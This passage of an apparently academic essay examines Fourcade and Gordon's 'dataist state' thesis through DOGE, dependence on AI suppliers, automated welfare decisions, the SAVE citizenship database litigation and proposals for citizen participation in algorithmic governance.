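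The order moves data between public bodies and does not itself give anything to companies, but it creates work for companies that connect databases. Venzke notes that the IRS was talking with Palantir about a portal that would give the rest of the federal government access to tax data.

### Whether DOGE was dataist

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump created in January 2025 with the businessman Elon Musk as its unofficial head, handled much of the data merging. By that November it no longer existed as a separate body. In *DOGE Blitzkrieg*, Roberge, Chartier-Edwards and Galaretta (2026) call DOGE's venture into artificial intelligence "the epitome" of the dataist state. They argue that technology billionaires turn technical expertise into political legitimacy, which they use to push the administration to automate quickly in the name of efficiency. This fits Fourcade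 and Gordon's fear that a state which judges itself by its digital services will yield to people who claim to run them better.

But a dataist government takes its goals from what it can measure, whereas DOGE's backers seem to have known what they wanted before they had the data. *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, blames the aims of the people involved, not the machines. It adds that DOGE produced few savings and few successful examples of automation. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who wrote about high-tech modernism with Fourcade, argues in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that the project's supporters wanted a bureaucracy that answered to the people at the top, and that speculation about AI encouraged them but was only one cause among many. Viljoen gives the clearest example of data serving an existing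 policy. She writes that the main obstacle to mass deportation is finding people, which a central database makes easier.

DOGE also ended the production of some federal datasets and gutted 18F, an agency of digital specialists who helped other parts of government, according to Ravn, N'Diaye and colleagues' *Governing by dismantling* (2026). They accept Fourcade and Gordon's view that access to data is essential to this kind of statecraft, but they propose a separate term, "data stifling", for deliberate interference that degrades public knowledge. A government that saw collecting and processing data as its main responsibility would have little reason to do this.

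In the most telling case, the government put thousands of living immigrants on the Social Security Administration's official list of the dead, reportedly to press them to leave the country. Viljoen explains that such a listing can immediately cut a person off from banking, credit cards and state benefits. A dataist official would want accurate records, because predictions depend on them, but these officials entered a falsehood for its effects. The episode is therefore poor evidence of dataism, but it supports the comparison with money. Banks act on the state's record, even when it is false, because the state issued it, much as shops accept a banknote.

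Roberge and colleagues are more convincing when they describe DOGE's use of AI as a performance. DOGE's leaders could have used the language of data and efficiency to justify their power even if data did not determine their goals.

### Dependence on AI suppliers

Large AI models can let private firms influence government without holding any of its data. Palantir's software works on records that the customer supplies, whereas a general-purpose model comes already trained, mostly on data from elsewhere. Its supplier can affect how officials summarise a case or sort applications. This extends Fourcade and Gordon's point that companies design the categories through which governments see. Data minting explains less here, because the supplier's power comes from controlling the model and the computing capacity behind it.

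Only a few companies have these resources, and governments already depended on some of them for storage. In a 2019 count that Taylor cites, Amazon's cloud business had 204 federal authorisations to maintain government data and Microsoft had 150. Keeping data in the country only partly reduces this dependence. Germany's AI system for public services will run in the cloud of a German firm, SAP, but Germany is developing it with OpenAI.

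### Public ownership and its limits

Fourcade and Gordon propose to change who owns digital infrastructure. Where feasible, they would turn its basic parts into public utilities and take essential services, possibly including search and social media, out of the market. Some platforms might suit public ownership, others might become cooperatives or open-source projects that nobody owns, and some should perhaps not exist at all. In the blog post, they call this programme "digital socialism". Part of the case for it is that some digital services tend towards monopoly. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so splitting one into five competing networks would make each worse.

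The events of 2025 make public ownership look more dangerous than it did when Fourcade and Gordon wrote. A state-owned search engine would hold records of what people ask about their health, debts and politics, and the order on silos shows how quickly a government can seek new uses for data it already holds. Running the search engine as a public utility, independent of ministers and subject to strict privacy laws, as supporters could propose, might not prevent such uses. Tax records also had strict legal protection, and De Mello lost the top legal job at the IRS after insisting on it.

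Fourcade and Gordon concede that the state is generally worse at digital services than specialist firms, at least under current conditions. Public investment could change that, and the 18F team had improved some government services, but such a team takes much longer to build than to dismantle. Cooperatives would have to attract users away from networks their friends already use. Open-source projects can share their code freely, but someone still has to pay for servers and staff.

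Fourcade and Gordon concede that restoring ownership to public bodies "will only go so far" if those bodies have learned to think like the companies. A public platform could rank and track people as a private one does. The paper's remedies also suit Google or Facebook better than Palantir, whose government customers can already demand different terms. With contractors, governments would probably achieve more through break clauses, published contracts and their own engineers than through a change of ownership.

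France has tried something between the two. A 2016 law that Taylor describes created a category of "data of public interest", which firms must open to public use in return for compensation. The category mostly covers data from partnerships between companies and public bodies. The public gains a right to use the data without owning or running the platform.

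## Who answers for automated decisions, and who decides what is measured

Whether a government database is publicly or privately controlled, somebody has to answer to the people it harms. Fourcade and Gordon argue that automation makes this less likely, because officials lose both control over decisions and the ability to explain them.

### How officials lose discretion and gain an excuse

Fourcade and Gordon start from Max Weber's ideal bureaucrat, who applied the rules impartially to everyone. Training and professional ethics gave people some reason to trust such an official's decisions in advance, and anyone who doubted a decision afterwards could ask the official to justify it. Real officials were often prejudiced or incompetent, so a computer might seem an improvement.

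Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare offices suggests that frontline workers instead begin to doubt their own judgment when the computer disagrees with it, and worry about losing their jobs. In *The Unfeeling State*, a review of Eubanks's book, Fourcade (2019) describes the frontline worker as "stripped of the ability to override the algorithm". "Learning Like a State", published the following year, is more cautious and acknowledges that some workers sabotage the systems or find ways around them.

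The reasons for a decision also become harder to recover, because a machine-learning model can combine so many factors that even its designers cannot explain the result. Fourcade and Gordon point out that the state can understand people more easily as they give up more data, but it can use that data in methods, such as neural networks, that make its own decisions harder to understand. Open-data websites do little to correct this, since a city can publish information such as bus timetables without explaining why it stopped someone's benefits.

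When a decision is automated, officials can say that they had to follow the computer and that they cannot explain what it did. Both statements may be true, which makes them an effective excuse.

The excuse also works without any AI. In Idaho, a new budgeting tool cut some disabled people's benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The American Civil Liberties Union, which sued on their behalf, says the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. It took four years and a class action with four thousand plaintiffs to trace the cuts to gross mistakes in an ordinary spreadsheet.

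A competent accountant could have found those mistakes if the state had handed over the file. Secrecy and the authority people give to a computer's output protected the officials. An agency that publishes and tests a complicated model may be easier to hold to account than one that hides a simple formula.

Fourcade questions whether automation is the real cause of the trouble with American welfare, which she calls "very much a political problem". If everyone had a right to healthcare, no algorithm would have to sort the deserving from the undeserving. This is a good answer to many of Eubanks's cases, but it is less complete for Idaho, because even a universal system would have to decide how much help each disabled person needs.

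### Whether caseworkers follow risk scores

Later evidence on how much discretion workers lose comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, one of the places Eubanks studied. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a program gives the case a risk score from 1 to 20, and call workers decide whether the county should investigate.

For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these errors in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The workers could still consult other records and what the caller had told them.

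A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, covered four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the disparity between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20 percent. The workers reduced it to 9 percent. In interviews, they described looking at the whole case and making allowances for information the algorithm lacked. The results on accuracy were less clear, so the study does not show that the workers' judgment was better in every respect.

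These findings count against the claim that workers are reduced to carrying out the software's decisions, at least where managers let them disagree with it. But while a worker who quietly corrects a bad score may spare the parents an investigation, the parents have no way of knowing about the score or challenging the next one.

### Proposals for legal repair

American administrative law already gives people some ways to challenge officials. Federal agencies must respond to public comments when they make rules, courts can review agency decisions, and the Freedom of Information Act lets people request agency records. Fourcade and Gordon think that decisions based on statistics need equivalent procedures, and they discuss two sets of proposals.

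In a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in procedure, Engstrom and colleagues see some advantage in automation. An agency that programs its priorities into software has to write down what officials might have left unsaid, which could give people more to challenge. But the law treats a rule as fixed, while a model can change whenever the agency trains it on new data. The version that rejected a claim may no longer be in use by the time the claimant's appeal is heard.

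Engstrom and colleagues therefore recommend AI oversight boards within agencies and new legal principles for reviewing algorithms. They also recommend "benchmarking", in which an agency has people decide some cases without AI and compares the results with AI-assisted decisions. This would show where the software differs from human practice, though it might not reveal a prejudice the software had learned from the same officials.

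The second proposal is the legal scholar Aziz Huq's "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 30 percent of the people it rates at 30 percent risk turn out to have the problem. Huq's standard is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality. A person could insist on a machine that met this standard, but not on having a human decide the case. The right would be hard to use without access to the system, a problem the plaintiffs in Idaho faced.

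An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the federal rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems in advance, assess their impact, monitor them, keep trained people in charge and offer those affected a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum covers only AI, so even a federal agency could use a spreadsheet like Idaho's without meeting the requirements.

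Fourcade and Gordon call the scholars' proposals "a good start" but caution that justifying a decision on the basis of the available data is different from justifying the collection of those data. For example, a welfare office might prove that its fraud scores were accurate and fair to every group without explaining why it needed claimants' travel records.

### The SAVE citizenship database

A lawsuit over the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system has raised both questions. Congress created SAVE in 1986 to let agencies check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. For almost forty years it mainly searched the immigration records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its predecessor, one person at a time, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

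In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. DHS connected SAVE to the records of the Social Security Administration, which hold the names, birth details, Social Security numbers and recorded citizenship of most Americans. It also let election officials upload an entire voter roll at once.

SAVE matches records and does not use machine learning. The Social Security Administration compares the uploaded names, birth dates and Social Security numbers with its own files, then returns the matches and any citizenship information it has. If those records suggest that a voter may not be a citizen, SAVE can also search immigration records, provided it has the person's immigration number. If SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, DHS tells the election official to ask the voter for proof. SAVE is not a case of inductive statecraft, because the government decided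 to look for noncitizens before it pooled the data.

Most of the known errors affect naturalised citizens. They don't have to tell the Social Security Administration that they have become citizens until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit, so its files may still list them as foreign. The agency warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own purposes but might be out of date for others. One voter in Virginia tried to correct the record before the November 2025 elections and failed, according to a sworn statement that the D.C. Circuit cites. In Texas, officials made wrongly flagged citizens prove their citizenship and cancelled some of their registrations.

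By September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Researchers at the Bipartisan Policy Center later found that 22 percent of the flagged people they examined were citizens, News From The States reported in *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026). If that share held for everyone flagged, about 6,300 of them would be citizens, but the researchers had detailed data from only four jurisdictions.

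Results were much worse in some counties. The Washington Times (2026) reported that SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, Texas, and that the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them. The Texas Tribune reported that SAVE flagged three people in Duval County, all of them citizens.

A defender of the system told The Washington Times that 98 percent accuracy was pretty good for a government programme. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because noncitizens on the voter rolls are rare. In seven states with about 35 million registered voters, The Texas Tribune found that SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens, some of them wrongly. A program that classified every one of those voters as a citizen would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but it would have found no noncitizens. The better measure is the share of flagged people who really are noncitizens.

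On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the expanded system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Sooknanan ruled that DHS and the Social Security Administration had broken the Social Security Act, which restricts the disclosure of Social Security numbers and related records. They had also broken the Privacy Act by sharing records without people's consent and by failing to invite public comment before using them in a new way. DHS launched the system in May 2025 but published no notice until the end of October, after the League had sued. In internal documents from July and September, DHS had recorded that the system did not comply with the Privacy Act.

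Sooknanan also found the overhaul arbitrary and criticised the agencies for using data they knew to be unreliable, but did not rule on the plaintiffs' separate claims under the Privacy Act's accuracy requirements. The limits on disclosure would have applied even if SAVE had never made a mistake. Fourcade and Gordon are therefore right to separate the two questions, though American law has recognised the difference since 1974. Their wording does not cover cases where a state has good reasons to collect a record but none to use it for something else. The government collected little new information for SAVE. It checked people's right to vote using records they had supplied in order to work and draw a pension.

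On 4 September a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 not to suspend the ruling during the government's appeal, largely because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing the case. On 25 September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the system operate again for now, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

Federal law bars states from removing voters systematically in the 90 days before a federal election but permits inquiries about individuals. The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order prevented the government from helping with those inquiries, NPR reported. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens whom SAVE might flag by mistake. The majority's order left the system's legality to be decided on appeal.

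The practical effect may have been modest. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, expected little change in how elections run and thought the decision might slightly improve the voter rolls. According to Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, the Bipartisan Policy Center concluded in December that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. This is sensible advice about how to use the results, but it does not settle whether the government should have pooled the records of tens of millions of citizens to find fewer than 30,000 possible noncitizens.

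### What it means to see like a citizen

Sooknanan ruled more than a year after the system's launch, when officials had run tens of millions of voter records through it. In Fourcade and Gordon's alternative, "seeing like a citizen", the people affected would have a say much earlier, when the state decides which problems to address and what to measure.

Fourcade and Gordon use "citizen" in a broad sense that can include stateless people and others without legal citizenship. They take their idea of a public from the philosopher John Dewey, who defined it as everyone an action affects, directly or indirectly. For SAVE, that would include naturalised voters and everyone else whose records DHS can now search. It would also include people who fear that illegal votes could cancel out their own, so consulting the public would not by itself produce agreement about the database.

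One way to consult such a public is an "administrative jury", a panel of ordinary citizens that would decide questions of environmental regulation. The legal scholar Conor Dwyer Reynolds proposed it, and Fourcade and Gordon defend it using Dewey's argument that a group with a good method of combining its views can be wiser than its members are separately. The jurors could question experts, as they do in a trial, so they would not need to be experts themselves.

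Evgeny Morozov suggests using "digital feedback infrastructures" for similar purposes. Residents could use them to get a local problem onto the public agenda, much as people in American cities already report potholes through 311. This would let residents, rather than the designers of sensors, decide what is worth recording. But people with time and confidence tend to complain more, so a city that relied on reports alone could neglect districts where people no longer expect its help.

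The part of the proposal that deals with algorithms comes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. He describes a first wave of algorithmic accountability that tries to make systems fairer, for example by checking them for bias and giving people some control over their data. The second wave concerns whether a system that ranks people should exist at all. San Francisco, for example, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, regardless of the technology's accuracy.

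Fourcade and Gordon would rather have internet users meet in groups to accept or reject a tracking system, based on its effects on society, than give each person a property right in their data. Someone who needs money may sell their data cheaply, whatever the consequences for others. It is unclear who would choose the members of these groups, or what would happen if two groups disagreed.

Citizens could also watch the government more closely. The political theorist Jeffrey Green argues that most people take part in politics as spectators, but can still exercise power if leaders do not control when and how the public sees them. Fourcade and Gordon imagine unannounced broadcasts of meetings between politicians and lobbyists, and public access to the deliberations of surveillance officials. They describe Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency as a possible first step, but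 concede that disclosures would change behaviour only if they were regular. Officials would also have a strong incentive to move important conversations out of public view.

### Amsterdam asks welfare recipients

Amsterdam has tried something close to second-wave accountability. The city developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for further investigation. It consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city ran a trial anyway, as Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in a joint 2025 investigation.

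The city had taken unusual care. When an early version of the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, the developers adjusted the training data and greatly reduced the difference. But in a 2023 trial on about 1,600 real applications, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

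The people most affected had reached the right conclusion before the trial, but only the trial persuaded the city. Engstrom and colleagues' benchmarking influenced the decision more than participation did, because the council could only advise. If the model had performed well, the city could have introduced it over the council's objections. Second-wave accountability would have required the council to have the power to refuse a system that worked.

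### What participation may cost

Fourcade and Gordon admit that seeing like a citizen will generally predict less well than the methods that markets use. But they think it can protect values that a prediction leaves out and draw on things that only the people involved know. A welfare recipient may know, for example, that a form confuses honest applicants, whose errors a fraud model could flag as signs of dishonesty. Whether these advantages make up for weaker prediction depends on the task, and a city deciding where to send ambulances needs a good forecast more than a debate.

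Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, raises a harder objection in *Recoding America* (2023). She argues that procedure already cripples American government, because officials must satisfy so many accumulated rules that they cannot deliver what the laws promise. In California's unemployment office, she met a claims processor who was still "the new guy" after seventeen years because the rules took so long to learn. Citizen juries and oversight boards could add to this burden. Engin and co-authors (2026) argue more generally that legitimacy without ability leaves government powerless.

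Fourcade and Gordon say little about this danger. They list Code for America among the promoters of a corporate idea of good government, in which responsiveness and customer service matter more than equity. But slow government is also inequitable, because delays do the most harm to those who depend most on the state, such as a disabled person whose benefits arrive six months late.

Pahlka's objection is stronger against procedures that apply to every form and software update than against a single early decision about whether to build a system that could take away someone's income or vote. Idaho avoided such scrutiny at the start, then spent four years in litigation over a spreadsheet. A panel of people who relied on the benefits would have taken time to convene, but it could have asked to see the formula before the cuts began.
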